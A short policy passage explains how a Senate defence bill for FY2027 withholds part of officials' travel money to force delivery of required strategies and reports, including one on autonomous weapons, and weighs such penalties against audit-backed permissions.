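Congress could put pressure on senior officials by withholding travel money, without restricting any weapon. The Senate committee's defence bill would limit the Air Force secretary's office to 85% of its travel money until the secretary delivers a required strategy for Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Another section limits funds until an independent analysis of missile defence in space is complete. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate version contains many travel restrictions like the one on the Air Force secretary's office. Congress could withhold 15% of the defence secretary's travel money until it receives the annual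 report on autonomous weapons with the required figures.

A travel restriction is a small penalty that a determined secretary might accept. A lapse in permission is stronger, but only if someone can check whether crews have complied. That would again require the log and an auditor with the authority to read it.
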